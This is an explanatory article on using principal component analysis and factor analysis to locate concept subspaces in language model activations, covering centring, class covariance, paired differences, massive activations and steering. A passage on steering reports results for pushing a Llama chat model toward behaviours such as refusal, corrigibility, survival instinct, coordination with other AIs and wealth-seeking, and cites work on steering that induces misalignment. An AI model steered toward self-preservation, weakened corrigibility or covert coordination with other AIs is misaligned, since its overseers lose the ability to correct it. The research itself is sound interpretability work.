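# Principal component analysis and factor analysis for finding concept subspaces in language model activations

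## Activations, concepts and subspaces

Principal component analysis (PCA) and factor analysis (FA) are statistical methods that describe many correlated measurements with a small number of underlying dimensions. Psychologists have used them on test scores, and biologists on genetic data, for decades. A language model represents text as lists of thousands of correlated numbers, and researchers now apply both methods to those lists. They hope to find that a concept such as ANIMALS or DAYS (the days of the week) occupies a small part of the model's internal space that a few directions can describe.

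Anyone who had found that part could use it to read the model, checking whether the model represents an animal at a given point in a text and which animal. They could also use it for *steering*, which means changing the model's internal numbers during generation to change what it writes. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for concepts with many values, describes steering as a lightweight alternative to prompting and fine-tuning, but reports that it did somewhat worse than prompting in earlier tests. Success also varies by concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found a single direction that could be used to control whether GPT-2 and Llama 2 produced singular or plural verbs, but the same procedure failed for grammatical gender in a French model.

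Principal component analysis (PCA) began with Pearson (1901), who in *On lines and planes of closest fit* looked for the straight line that best fits a set of points when every coordinate contains measurement error. Ordinary regression gives two different lines, depending on which variable you predict from the other. Pearson treated all coordinates alike by minimising the squared perpendicular distances from the points to the line. Harold Hotelling developed the idea independently in the 1930s and gave PCA its name. Factor analysis began with *General Intelligence* (1904), in which the psychologist Charles Spearman reported how schoolboys' results in four subjects correlated with each other, with their ability to tell musical pitches apart and with their musical talent. Every pair correlated, from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for pitch and music. Spearman explained this by one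 unobserved function common to all the scores, plus something specific to each. He left the nature of the common function to later research. A factor found in a language model's activations is likewise only a pattern of correlation at first, and further work has to establish what it represents, if anything.

### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector called the *residual stream*. It starts as the token's embedding, which is a learned vector, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the usual reference for this view, in which the stream is a shared channel between the network's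 parts.

An *activation* is the vector x, with d coordinates, that the model holds at one layer and one token position. Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and a d of 4,096, so a sentence of twenty tokens produces 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers. Information moves between positions only through attention, the component of each layer that uses information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last position's activation can depend on the whole text so far.

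We have little reason to expect a single coordinate to represent anything a person would recognise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes coordinates, which belong to the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. It represents a feature as a direction in the residual stream, and that direction generally combines many coordinates.

### Variance, covariance and projection

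Pearson's own worked example makes a good picture. He took ten points on a flat sheet, running from (0, 5.9) at the upper left to (7.4, 1.5) at the lower right, all close to a straight line. Their mean, mu, is the point (3.82, 3.70). *Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean in one coordinate, and here it comes to 5.64 horizontally and 1.72 vertically. *Covariance* measures whether two coordinates move together: multiply each point's horizontal deviation from the mean by its vertical deviation, then average over the points. The result is −3.04, negative because the points further to the right sit lower down. (Correlation is the same quantity rescaled to lie between −1 and 1; for these points it is −0.98.)

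With d coordinates there is a covariance for every pair, and together they fill a d by d table, the covariance matrix:

S = (1/n) Σ (x_i − mu)(x_i − mu)^T

Here n is the number of activations, x_i is the i-th activation, and the variances are on the diagonal. For d = 4,096, the table has about 8.4 million distinct entries. PCA and FA are two ways to summarise it.

*Projection* means dropping a point perpendicularly onto a line or plane. Pearson's best line passes through the mean, mu, with a slope of −0.546, so a vector of length one along it is u = (0.878, −0.479). When a point x is projected onto this line, the number u^T(x − mu) gives the projection's signed distance from the mean. For the point (0, 5.9), this number is −4.41, which puts the projection at (−0.05, 5.81). The projection is only 0.10 from the original point, so this one number replaces the point's two coordinates with little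 error.

For the whole set, the variance along the line, u^T S u, is 7.30 out of a total of 7.36, which leaves 0.06 across it. Because the total is fixed, the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points also has the greatest variance along it. PCA extends the search for such a line to subspaces of any number of dimensions.

The *Gaussian* or normal distribution is the familiar bell curve. In one dimension about 68% of values fall within one standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the mean. In two dimensions it is a cloud, densest in the middle, whose lines of equal density are ellipses, and in three dimensions the cloud can take the shape of a ball, a cigar or a pancake. The mean and the covariance matrix determine it completely. If the covariance is S, the density at x is proportional to

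exp(−½ (x − mu)^T S^(−1) (x − mu))

Pearson showed that the line that best fits a set of points runs along the long axis of their correlation ellipse. His method works for any set of points, whereas the usual form of factor analysis assumes Gaussian data. If a concept's activations form several separate clumps, we can still compute their mean and covariance, but these do not reveal the clumps.

### Concepts with two values and concepts with many

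Refusal is a binary concept, since a model either declines a request or goes along with it. Appapogu and colleagues note that a single direction often suffices for steering a binary concept. This is plausible because the average activations of two groups always lie on one line.

ANIMALS is a *multinomial concept*, meaning one with many values. These values fall into categories, such as mammals (lion, beaver, horse) and reptiles. A single direction can only rank the animals from one end to the other. Three equally distant values need a plane, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, and K values can need up to K − 1 dimensions. Guerner and colleagues give each concept subspace K − 1 dimensions, so the subspace for singular versus plural has one dimension.

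For larger concepts, the rule gives only an upper limit on the number of dimensions. The seven days of the week could take up six dimensions if they were unrelated points, but earlier work that Appapogu and colleagues cite found that they tend to form a circle, which takes up only two. Nobody knows in advance how many dimensions ANIMALS needs.

### Linear and affine subspaces

A subspace is the general form of the line in Pearson's picture. An *affine subspace* of k dimensions contains every point that one can write as

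x = Lq + b

where b is a fixed vector of d coordinates, the *offset*, L is a matrix with d rows and k columns, and q is any list of k numbers. Each column of L is a direction, and q gives the distance to move along each of them from b. Appapogu and colleagues require the columns of L to have length one and to be perpendicular to each other. Factor analysis produces an L without that property, but its columns span a subspace in the same way. A *linear subspace* is the case b = 0, so it always passes through the origin, the point at which every coordinate is zero.

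In Pearson's example, d is 2, k is 1, L is the vector (0.878, −0.479) and b is the mean, (3.82, 3.70). Setting b to zero while keeping L gives a line with the right slope that misses the centre of the points by 5.08, about twenty times their typical distance from the correct line. We need b to specify where the points are, because L describes only how they differ from one another.

A three-dimensional version is a pancake-shaped cloud of points above the floor of a room, with the origin in one corner of the floor. Two directions describe the cloud well, but only with an offset b from the origin to the plane of the pancake. Any point in that plane would serve as b, since moving b along the columns of L gives the same plane. The usual choice is the mean activation of the concept's examples, which Appapogu and colleagues use for every affine method they compare. The choice matters when someone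 samples points at random around b, because b then determines which part of the plane the points come from.

Looking for a concept's subspace assumes that one exists. Guerner and colleagues use the name "linear subspace hypothesis" for the claim that some linear subspace contains all of a model's information about a concept, and they trace it to work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016. Other researchers have proposed polytopes (shapes with flat sides) or curved surfaces instead. A subspace can contain such a shape without matching it. For example, the plane that contains the circle of weekdays also includes the points inside and outside the circle, which may not correspond to any day.

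### Completeness and exclusivity

Appapogu and colleagues require any representation of a concept to have *completeness*, meaning that it holds everything relevant to the concept, and *exclusivity*, meaning that it holds nothing else. They compare these to recall, the share of relevant items that a search finds, and precision, the share of found items that are relevant. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. The full d-dimensional space is complete for every concept, and a direction that only separates lions from horses could be perfectly exclusive but incomplete because it misses birds.

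Guerner and colleagues give a stricter version for linear subspaces. Projection splits each activation into a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. If the subspace is complete, the inside part retains all the information about the concept (encapsulation) and the perpendicular part retains none (erasure). If it is exclusive, the inside part gives no further information about the next word once the concept's value is known (containment), and the perpendicular part keeps all such further information (stability). They measure information by how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and they compute it from the model's own word probabilities.

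Correlated features can spoil this measurement. Guerner and colleagues imagine a language in which *go* occurs only in the singular, 70% of the time, and *walk* only in the plural, the other 30%. If exactly the right direction for number is removed, the rest of the activation still carries all 0.88 bits of information about number, because it identifies the verb. Reducing this to zero would require deleting the verb too. To avoid this, they treat the two parts as independent. They combine the part of one activation inside the subspace with the perpendicular part of another, and measure information on the resulting artificial activations.

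Guerner and colleagues then tested subspaces from LEACE, an existing method for erasing concepts linearly, on verbal number, French gender and opinions in restaurant reviews. The average ratios were 0.64 for erasure, 0.50 for encapsulation and 0.77 for containment, where 1 is ideal. These fall well short of the ideal even though all the concepts were two-valued, which is the simple case. They could not tell whether LEACE had found the wrong subspaces because of correlated features or whether the models encode the concepts non-linearly.

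### Other methods for finding directions

Researchers compare PCA and FA with three other methods. One is *difference in means*, which subtracts the average activation of one group of examples from that of another and uses the resulting vector as the concept's direction. For a concept with many values, Appapogu and colleagues compute this difference for every pair of values and keep the leading directions of the resulting set of vectors.

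A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label, such as which animal a sentence is about, from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. Its weights give the concept's directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions from activations on general text and reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few of them. It is trained without concept labels, so a researcher must then find the dictionary entries that respond to animals.

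Difference in means and probes need labels, and sparse autoencoders need labelled examples for that final selection. PCA and FA need only activations from text about the concept. This makes them easy to apply, but they rely entirely on how those activations vary. If every sentence about a bird in the data also mentions flying, neither method can separate the concept of a bird from the concept of flying.

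## Choosing and centring the activations

PCA and factor analysis use no labels, so a researcher controls the results mainly by choosing which activations to analyse. The usual choices are activations from general text, activations from text about one concept, differences between the activations of paired examples, and the average activation for each value of a concept.

### General text and text about one concept

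In general text, nearly everything varies at once. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, give the example of the word *boat*. A model may represent that boats float and carry people, but also that the word is an English noun, begins with b and rhymes with *coat*. To test how much this other information interferes, they did arithmetic on activations from Llama 2 7B. If you subtract Greece from Athens and add China, the nearest word should be Beijing. Raw activations gave the right word 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when they first multiplied the activations by weights from attention heads that copy word meanings, which filters out much of the information about spelling and grammar.

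PCA has no such filter, so its first directions on general text describe the largest differences between passages, which might be language, topic or position in the sentence. If only one activation in a hundred concerns an animal, the variance among animals contributes a hundredth of what it would in a set containing only animals. This is why sparse autoencoders, which start from general text, need large dictionaries.

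Texts about one concept share a subject, such as animals, but differ in its value, such as lion or frog. Appapogu and colleagues take the activation just before the animal's name in sentences that describe an animal. The model has to predict the name at that point, so the activations should differ by animal. They also differ in other ways, because a sentence about a lion may mention Africa and a sentence about a frog may be shorter.

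The prompt can reduce this variation further. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) insert each text into a template that asks the model to consider how much of a concept, such as truthfulness, it contains. The template ends just before the answer, and they take the activation at the last token. In their experience, showing the model striking examples without such a question does not guarantee a clear response.

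### Why the mean has to go

PCA looks for directions only after someone has removed the mean. This takes four steps:

1. Average the n activations to get mu.
2. Subtract mu from every activation.
3. Find the directions of greatest variance in what remains.
4. Keep mu as the offset of the affine subspace.

If you skip the subtraction, PCA works on a different matrix:

(1/n) Σ x_i x_i^T = S + mu mu^T

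The extra term adds the squared length of the mean along the direction of mu and nothing along directions perpendicular to it. When the mean is long compared with the spread of the data, the first direction points almost straight at the mean. In Pearson's ten-point example, the squared length of the mean is 28.3, while the variance along his best line is 7.30. Without centring, the first direction is (0.78, 0.63), which is 5 degrees from the direction of the mean and 67 degrees from Pearson's line. It mostly describes where the points are relative to the origin and captures little of how they differ from one another.

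It also matters which mean you subtract. Suppose you subtract the mean activation of general text from a set of animal activations, using software that does not centre the data again. All the animal activations then share a constant offset, equal to the difference between the animal mean and the general mean. If that offset is large, the first direction mostly represents it. This direction could help detect that a passage is about animals, but would not help distinguish between animals.

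Subtracting the animals' own mean, by contrast, removes what the animal sentences have in common, including whatever marks them as being about animals, and leaves only the differences between them. The offset still contains this shared information, which probably helps to explain why Appapogu and colleagues got better steering from subspaces with an offset than from the same subspaces without one.

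### Variation between values and within them

Even after centring, the activations for a single animal differ from sentence to sentence. Let the concept have C values, or classes, and let class c have n_c activations with mean mu_c. The deviation of any activation in that class from the overall mean has two parts:

x_i − mu = (mu_c − mu) + (x_i − mu_c)

The first bracket says how the average lion activation differs from the average animal activation. The last bracket says how this particular lion sentence differs from the average lion sentence. Within each class the last brackets add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish when we multiply out and average. The covariance matrix is then a sum of two matrices:

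S = S_B + S_W

S_B = Σ_c (n_c/n) (mu_c − mu)(mu_c − mu)^T

S_W = (1/n) Σ_c Σ_(i in c) (x_i − mu_c)(x_i − mu_c)^T

S_B is the *between-class covariance* and S_W is the *within-class covariance*. PCA on the raw activations finds the unit vector u that maximises the total variance, u^T S_B u + u^T S_W u, regardless of how much each term contributes. Suppose one direction separates the animals and has a between-class variance of 4 and a within-class variance of 1, while a perpendicular direction tracks sentence length and has a between-class variance of 0 and a within-class variance of 9. PCA ranks sentence length first because its total variance is 9, compared with 5 for the direction that separates the animals.

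*Centroid PCA* replaces each class with its mean and runs PCA on the C means. Averaging m independent sentences divides the within-class variance by m, so the covariance of the means is roughly S_B + S_W/m. With two sentences per animal, the two directions in the example both have a variance of 4.5. With a hundred, the variance is 4.01 along the animal direction and 0.09 along the sentence-length direction. Averaging only removes differences unrelated to the class. If the lion sentences are consistently longer than the frog sentences, length is part of S_B and averaging won't remove it.

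Centroid PCA can find at most C − 1 dimensions, because the deviations mu_c − mu, weighted by n_c, sum to zero, so any one of them is determined by the others. PCA on raw activations does not have this limit. If someone keeps 100 dimensions from it for the seven days of the week, at least 94 of them contain only within-class variation.

The pairwise version of difference in means that Appapogu and colleagues use finds the same directions as centroid PCA with every class given equal weight. If we multiply the difference between each pair of class means by its own transpose and add up over all pairs, the result is C times the corresponding sum for the centred means, where C is the number of classes, and this constant factor doesn't change the directions.

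Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, applied centroid PCA to speech models. They averaged the activations for each of 40 speakers and each of 39 phones (individual speech sounds). The speaker directions were nearly perpendicular to the phone directions. In their largest model, the top 20 speaker directions had an average similarity of 0.13 to the closest phone direction, on a scale where 1 means parallel. Removing the speaker directions raised the error rate for classifying speakers from 0.45% to 82%, while the error rate for classifying phones stayed at about 25%. PCA on the raw activations gave no comparably clear pattern, and they concluded that averaging seemed necessary to overcome noise.

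They also averaged over every combination of speaker and phone, so that both varied in the same data. Phones dominated, and the first direction that matched a speaker direction but no phone direction was the thirteenth. A researcher studying speakers would have missed it by keeping only the top ten directions.

Centroid PCA ignores S_W, the variation within classes, so it can choose a direction that separates the class averages widely even though individual examples overlap too much to tell the classes apart. *Linear discriminant analysis* corrects for this by looking for directions with a high ratio of between-class to within-class variance. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) compared the two, along with LEACE and other methods, on the speech model HuBERT. The subspaces from linear discriminant analysis retained nearly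 all the phone information, but much of it was also available outside them. Centroid PCA left less phone information outside its subspaces but often retained less inside them. Its speaker subspace also contained phonetic information, which shows that the near-perpendicular directions found in the earlier study do not guarantee a clean separation of speaker and phonetic information.

### Differences between pairs

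Another way to remove unwanted variation is to use pairs of texts that match in everything except one property. Subtracting one text's activation from the other's cancels whatever they share. Zou and colleagues built their method, *linear artificial tomography*, on this idea. They collect 5 to 128 pairs, subtract the activations in each pair, rescale the differences and run PCA on them. The first principal component becomes a "reading vector", and its dot product with a new activation gives a score for the concept.

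Zou and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. When they picked the answer with the highest truthfulness score, three sizes of Llama 2 averaged between 57% and 61% accuracy, depending on the examples used to find the vector. The standard method, which picks the answer the model gives the highest probability, averaged 32%. On other question sets, a small fraction of runs could do much worse than average. They explain that there are few examples compared with the number of coordinates, so a random sample sometimes contains a superficial feature that the first component captures instead of the intended concept.

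Centring needs particular care here. Write each difference as

δ_i = v + e_i

where v is the shift common to all pairs, which is the direction we want, and e_i is whatever else differs in pair i. The mean of the differences is close to v, so subtracting it leaves only the e_i. Suppose v has length 3, the e_i have variance 1 along v, and they have variance 4 along some direction to do with topic. Before centring, the average squared size of the differences is 10 along v and 4 along the topic direction. After centring it is 1 and 4, and PCA picks topic. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, point out the extreme case. If every difference equals v exactly, the centred differences are all zero and the first component is undefined, even though a simple average would recover v perfectly.

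Reversing the signs of some differences solves the problem. Zou and colleagues reverse every other difference for what they call functions, such as lying, where they know which member of each pair has the property. The mean is then close to zero, so centring removes almost nothing. PCA can still find the direction because v and −v lie on the same line. For concepts, they usually pair texts at random without labels, which already mixes the signs. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, has an option that subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members. This turns the two activations into δ_i/2 and −δ_i/2, whose mean is exactly zero. In all these cases, PCA does not determine which direction along the line corresponds to the property, so someone has to set the sign afterwards using labelled examples.

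Other recent work does centre the differences. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) sets the mean difference aside, runs PCA on the rest and then adds the two together, so the mean difference is kept. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) combines the leading directions of the centred differences and rescales the result to the length of the mean difference, but the resulting vector need not point in the same direction as the mean difference.

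Im and Li also tested how well these vectors steer a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The tests covered seven behaviours, including refusal and wealth-seeking, and each question had two possible answers. The mean difference did best on all seven behaviours. The figures below are the percentages of answers that showed the desired behaviour.

| Behaviour | Mean difference | PCA on differences | PCA on raw activations |
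|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90 | 64 | 66 |
| Corrigibility | 90 | 68 | 62 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 32 | 32 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 74 | 48 | 48 |
| One-box tendency | 64 | 48 | 50 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 58 | 58 |
| Wealth-seeking | 62 | 56 | 56 |

Im and Li support this with a proof that the mean difference is the best steering vector, where "best" means that it gives the smallest average squared distance between the shifted activations and their partners. The mean minimises that quantity almost by definition, so the table is stronger evidence than the proof. But the table may be somewhat unfair to the original method, because their formula for PCA on differences leaves out the alternating signs. Without those signs, centring would remove much of v.

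PCA and the mean difference can also agree. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), language models played many different characters. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the researchers computed one vector for each of more than 275 character types, such as teacher or trickster, and ran PCA on these vectors. The first component roughly ranked the characters by how much they resembled the model's default assistant. Its similarity to the difference between the assistant's mean and the mean of the other characters was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models tested. *The Assistant Axis* still recommends the mean difference for other models, because the assistant may not dominate the variation in them.

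### Massive activations and outlier coordinates

Some of the largest variation in a language model's activations has little to do with the meaning of the text. A few coordinates take enormous values, called *massive activations*, at a few tokens, typically the first. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens. In the second layer, only the first token developed massive activations, which can reach about 400 in this model. Mao and colleagues traced the massive activations to a single coordinate in the input to one part of that layer, where the first token had a value of 8.8 and all its other coordinates were below 2. They confirmed the mechanism in six models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

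*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the large values grow several hundredfold at one layer and then persist in the residual stream, so they are present in the middle layers, where researchers often look for concepts. Changing the architecture may not remove them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports an attempt to make them unnecessary by giving small models a separate, protected channel for their answer. The models developed the same kind of outlier in that channel.

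A coordinate that is very large in a few activations can dominate PCA. Suppose a coordinate is 400 in one activation out of a thousand and close to zero in the rest. Its variance is about 160. If the data include the first token of every twenty-token sentence, and the coordinate is 400 at each of them, the variance rises to 7,600. If each of the model's other 2,047 coordinates had a variance of 1, this coordinate would account for 79% of the total, and the first principal component would mostly separate first tokens from the rest. A coordinate that is equally large in every activation doesn't cause this problem, because centring removes it. *Rogue dimensions*, as coordinates that dominate across many tokens are often called, are therefore a problem for centred PCA only to the extent that they vary.

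The simplest remedy is to leave out the affected tokens. Taking only the last token of each prompt, as Zou and colleagues usually do, avoids most of them. Another remedy is to *standardise* the data by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that in PCA an outlier coordinate counts for no more than any other. But standardising also magnifies coordinates that hardly vary, and much of their variation may be noise. It also requires converting the directions back to the original units before steering. Dropping the outlier coordinates avoids both problems but loses any information they contained about the concept.

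Unlike PCA, factor analysis gives every coordinate its own noise variance and adapts to a change of scale, so standardising makes little difference. If one coordinate has extreme values unrelated to the others, factor analysis can treat them as noise in that coordinate. However, massive activations usually affect several coordinates at the same token, and factor analysis represents a pattern shared by several coordinates as a latent factor. Removing those tokens should therefore matter more than rescaling. These predictions follow from the algebra and would be worth checking on concept data.

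### Whether an unsupervised method can study a chosen concept

Naowarat and colleagues left PCA out of their comparison because, they argue, unsupervised methods such as PCA and sparse autoencoders may find subspaces that turn out to be interpretable, but "cannot be used to analyze given concepts of interest". For example, in one experiment they looked for gender and for profession in the same set of short biographies, and PCA would return the same subspace for both.

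The benchmark by Appapogu and colleagues lists PCA and factor analysis as methods that use no labels but do use data about the concept. Someone who collects only sentences about animals has already chosen the concept to study, even without labelling them. Zou and colleagues rely on the same idea when they apply PCA to an unlabelled dataset that "primarily varies in the concept of interest".

I think the reply succeeds for data of that kind, but it concedes a good deal.

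Restricting the data selects the concept for PCA to analyse, but PCA still can't distinguish variation due to the concept's values from other variation, so the within-class covariance remains. Restricting the data also takes nearly as much work as labelling it. Appapogu and colleagues generated their sentences animal by animal, so they knew the label of every activation and could run centroid PCA on the same data with no extra labelling.

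In their tests, PCA and factor analysis nevertheless scored about as well as the methods that use labels. Within-class variation may do little harm when the sentences are this uniform. The scores may also not be very sensitive to the choice of directions, because much of the benefit came from the offset.

PCA finds directions without using labels, but where labels exist, we can use them to check directly which directions relate to the concept. For each component u, the ratio u^T S_B u / u^T S u is the share of its variance that lies between classes. In the earlier example, this share is 80% for the direction that separates the animals and zero for the sentence-length direction.

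## How PCA finds a subspace

Once someone has chosen the activations, PCA is a fixed calculation with one setting, the rank k.

### The calculation

Stack the centred activations as the rows of a matrix X, so that row i is (x_i − mu)^T and X has n rows and d columns. A *singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes this matrix as a product of three simpler ones:

X = V D U^T

The columns of U are the principal components, also called the right singular vectors of X. They are perpendicular unit vectors with d coordinates each. D is a diagonal matrix of *singular values* s_1, s_2, ... in decreasing order. V has one row per activation, and the product VD gives each activation's position along every component. PCA keeps the first k columns of U as U_k. The subspace passes through the mean mu and consists of all points mu + U_k q, where q is any list of k numbers.

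For any activation x, the k numbers U_k^T (x − mu) are its *scores*, and the nearest point in the subspace is mu + U_k U_k^T (x − mu). In Pearson's example, the point (0, 5.9) has a single score, −4.41.

The SVD also gives the covariance matrix:

S = (1/n) X^T X = U (D²/n) U^T

The principal components are therefore the *eigenvectors* of S, the directions in which multiplying by S stretches a vector without turning it. The stretch factor is the *eigenvalue*. For component j it is λ_j = s_j²/n, which is also the variance of the data along that component. Pearson's ten points have eigenvalues of 7.30 and 0.06. Scores on different components are always uncorrelated.

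Concept datasets often have fewer activations than coordinates. With 200 sentences about animals and a d of 4,096, S has 16.8 million entries, but the matrix X X^T has only 200 rows and 200 columns. It contains the dot product of every pair of centred activations, and it leads to the same components. If v is an eigenvector of X X^T with length one and eigenvalue s², then

X^T X (X^T v) = X^T (X X^T v) = s² (X^T v)

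so X^T v is an eigenvector of X^T X, and dividing it by s gives it length one. Because the centred activations add up to zero, at most n − 1 components have any variance. Two hundred sentences can give at most 199 components, however large the model is.

### Greatest variance and smallest error

Pearson's line was both the closest to his points and the one along which they varied most. Pythagoras' theorem shows that these two criteria agree for subspaces of any number of dimensions. For every activation,

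‖x − mu‖² = ‖U_k^T (x − mu)‖² + ‖(x − mu) − U_k U_k^T (x − mu)‖²

The left side is the squared distance from the mean. The first term on the right is the squared length of the part inside the subspace, and the second is the squared *reconstruction error*. Averaged over the data, the left side is the total variance, which doesn't depend on the subspace, so increasing the variance inside the subspace reduces the average error by the same amount.

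It remains to show that the first k eigenvectors are the best choice. Take any k-dimensional subspace through the mean, and let w_j be the squared length of u_j after projection onto it. Each w_j lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to k. The variance inside the subspace is

w_1 λ_1 + w_2 λ_2 + … + w_d λ_d

This sum is largest when the k largest eigenvalues have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, which happens when the subspace is the span of U_k. The mean is also the best offset, because moving the subspace a perpendicular distance t from the mean adds t² to the average squared error.

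*Explained variance* is the share of the total variance that the subspace captures, or (λ_1 + … + λ_k) / (λ_1 + … + λ_d). For Pearson's line it is 99%.

### A four-coordinate example

Suppose the activations have only four coordinates, with this covariance matrix:

```
      1.5   1     1     0
S =   1     1.5   1     0
      1     1     1.5   0
      0     0     0     5
```

The first three coordinates tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.67 between each pair. One unobserved variable with variance 1 that moves all three equally, plus separate noise of variance 0.5 in each, would produce exactly these numbers. The fourth coordinate varies a great deal but has no relation to the others. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues are:

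| Direction | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 5 | 53% |
| (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3 | 3.5 | 37% |
| (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | 0.5 | 5% |
| (1, 1, −2, 0)/√6 | 0.5 | 5% |

With k = 1, PCA keeps only the fourth coordinate. This explains 5/9.5, or 53%, of the variance and misses everything the first three coordinates share. An activation that differs from the mean by (2, 2, 2, 1) becomes (0, 0, 0, 1) after projection. This is still the best choice by PCA's criterion, average squared error, which is 4.5 for the fourth coordinate and 6 for the shared direction. With k = 2, PCA includes both directions and explains 89% of the variance.

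PCA ranks directions only by variance, whether that variance is spread over many coordinates or comes from just one. If the first three coordinates tracked the animal and the fourth were a rogue dimension, the one-dimensional subspace PCA finds would contain nothing about animals.

### Explained variance in real models

The variance in language model activations can be much more lopsided than in this example. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran ten models on Wikipedia text and collected activations from the middle layer. The first principal component accounted for between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance, which they attribute to massive activations in a few coordinates. Such coordinates may matter a great deal to the model without carrying any information about a concept. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*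 describes them as acting like constant bias terms, and removing them makes the model collapse.

A high explained variance can therefore be misleading. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations, but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. If the first component has a share w_1 of the total variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost exactly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is 1/(1 − w_1) times the unexplained share of the total. That factor is about 890 in this model. The same arithmetic applies to PCA. A single component would explain 99.9% of the variance in these activations, but it probably wouldn't separate one animal from another.

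Leaving out the first token, where massive activations typically occur, does not always help. In Llama-3.1-8B it reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. Anyone using PCA on a new model should check this share before interpreting the components. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) instead divides each activation by its own length before centring, so that a few very long ones cannot dominate.

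Explained variance also depends on the text. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), PCA on GPT-2 activations needed 14 components to explain 90% of the variance for controlled prompts with words about time, and 33 for prompts with geographical words. On general web text, 256 components explained only 74.5% of the variance in activations not used for fitting. Concept data seem to have fewer important dimensions than general text, although controlled prompts also vary less in other ways.

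The 74.5% is hard to reconcile with Delisle and Tan's finding that a single component held 97% of the variance in a neighbouring layer of GPT-2. The results probably differ because the two studies handled massive activations differently. Percentages from different studies are comparable only if the researchers kept the same tokens and scaled the activations in the same way.

### Rotating and rescaling the data

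If we rotate the data by replacing every x with Rx, where R is a rotation matrix, the covariance becomes R S R^T. This has the same eigenvalues as S, and each component u becomes Ru. In the four-coordinate example, some rotation turns the fourth axis into the direction (1, 1, 1, 1)/2. The variance of 5 would then be spread over all four coordinates and would look like a shared pattern, but PCA would still rank it first, with 53% of the variance. PCA's ranking therefore doesn't depend on whether variance is private to one coordinate, since that changes with the choice of axes.

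This is an advantage if the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that the residual stream's individual coordinates were no easier to interpret than random directions, at least in the small Pythia models they examined. Massive activations are an exception, because they are concentrated in particular coordinates.

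Rescaling a single coordinate, however, can change the answer completely. Halving the fourth coordinate in the example reduces its variance from 5 to 1.25. The first component is then (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3, which is perpendicular to the old one and explains 61% of the new total variance. This switch happens whenever the coordinate is scaled to below 84% of its original size. Standardising all four coordinates also puts the shared direction first, with 58% of the variance, and the fourth coordinate second, with 25%.

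The subspace PCA finds depends on the scale of each coordinate. In data with mixed units, for example, measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000. Activations have no such units, but most transformers normalise the residual stream before each component uses it, and this step usually multiplies every coordinate by its own learned weight. PCA can therefore give different subspaces before and after normalisation, even for the same tokens.

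### What the data determine

The best k-dimensional subspace is unique if λ_k is larger than λ_(k+1). In the four-coordinate example, it is unique for k = 1 and k = 2 but not for k = 3. All directions whose first three coordinates add up to zero and whose fourth is zero have the same variance, 0.5, so PCA software might return (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 or (1, 1, −2, 0)/√6 as the third direction, and the two are equally good.

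Exact ties are rare in a sample, but near-ties are common, and then the answer depends on which examples are in the data. Sampling can reverse the order even when the true variances are 5 and 3.5. In about 4% of samples of 100 Gaussian activations with this covariance, the shared direction would have a higher variance than the fourth coordinate. The chance would be much higher if the true variances were 3.6 and 3.5. The order doesn't matter if the subspace contains both directions.

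The sign of each component is also arbitrary, so a positive score might indicate mammals in one run and reptiles in another, even though the subspace is the same.

How much the signs and rotation of the components matter depends on how the subspace is used. Appapogu and colleagues sample points from a subspace by spreading them equally in all k directions around the mean, so changing the signs of the components or rotating them within the subspace doesn't change the distribution of the points. The signs and rotation do matter if someone names the first component "size" and the second "danger", because those names describe individual directions.

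### Why a component need not be a concept

Suppose a model represents an animal's size along a direction a and its colour, from pale to dark, along a direction b. The directions are unit vectors 60 degrees apart, and the two properties vary independently with variance 1. The covariance matrix is then S = aa^T + bb^T. Its first component lies along a + b, with a variance of 1.5, and its second lies along a − b, with a variance of 0.5. The first component is high for animals that are both large and dark, and the second separates large pale animals from small dark ones. Neither component represents size or colour alone, but together they span the same plane as a and b.

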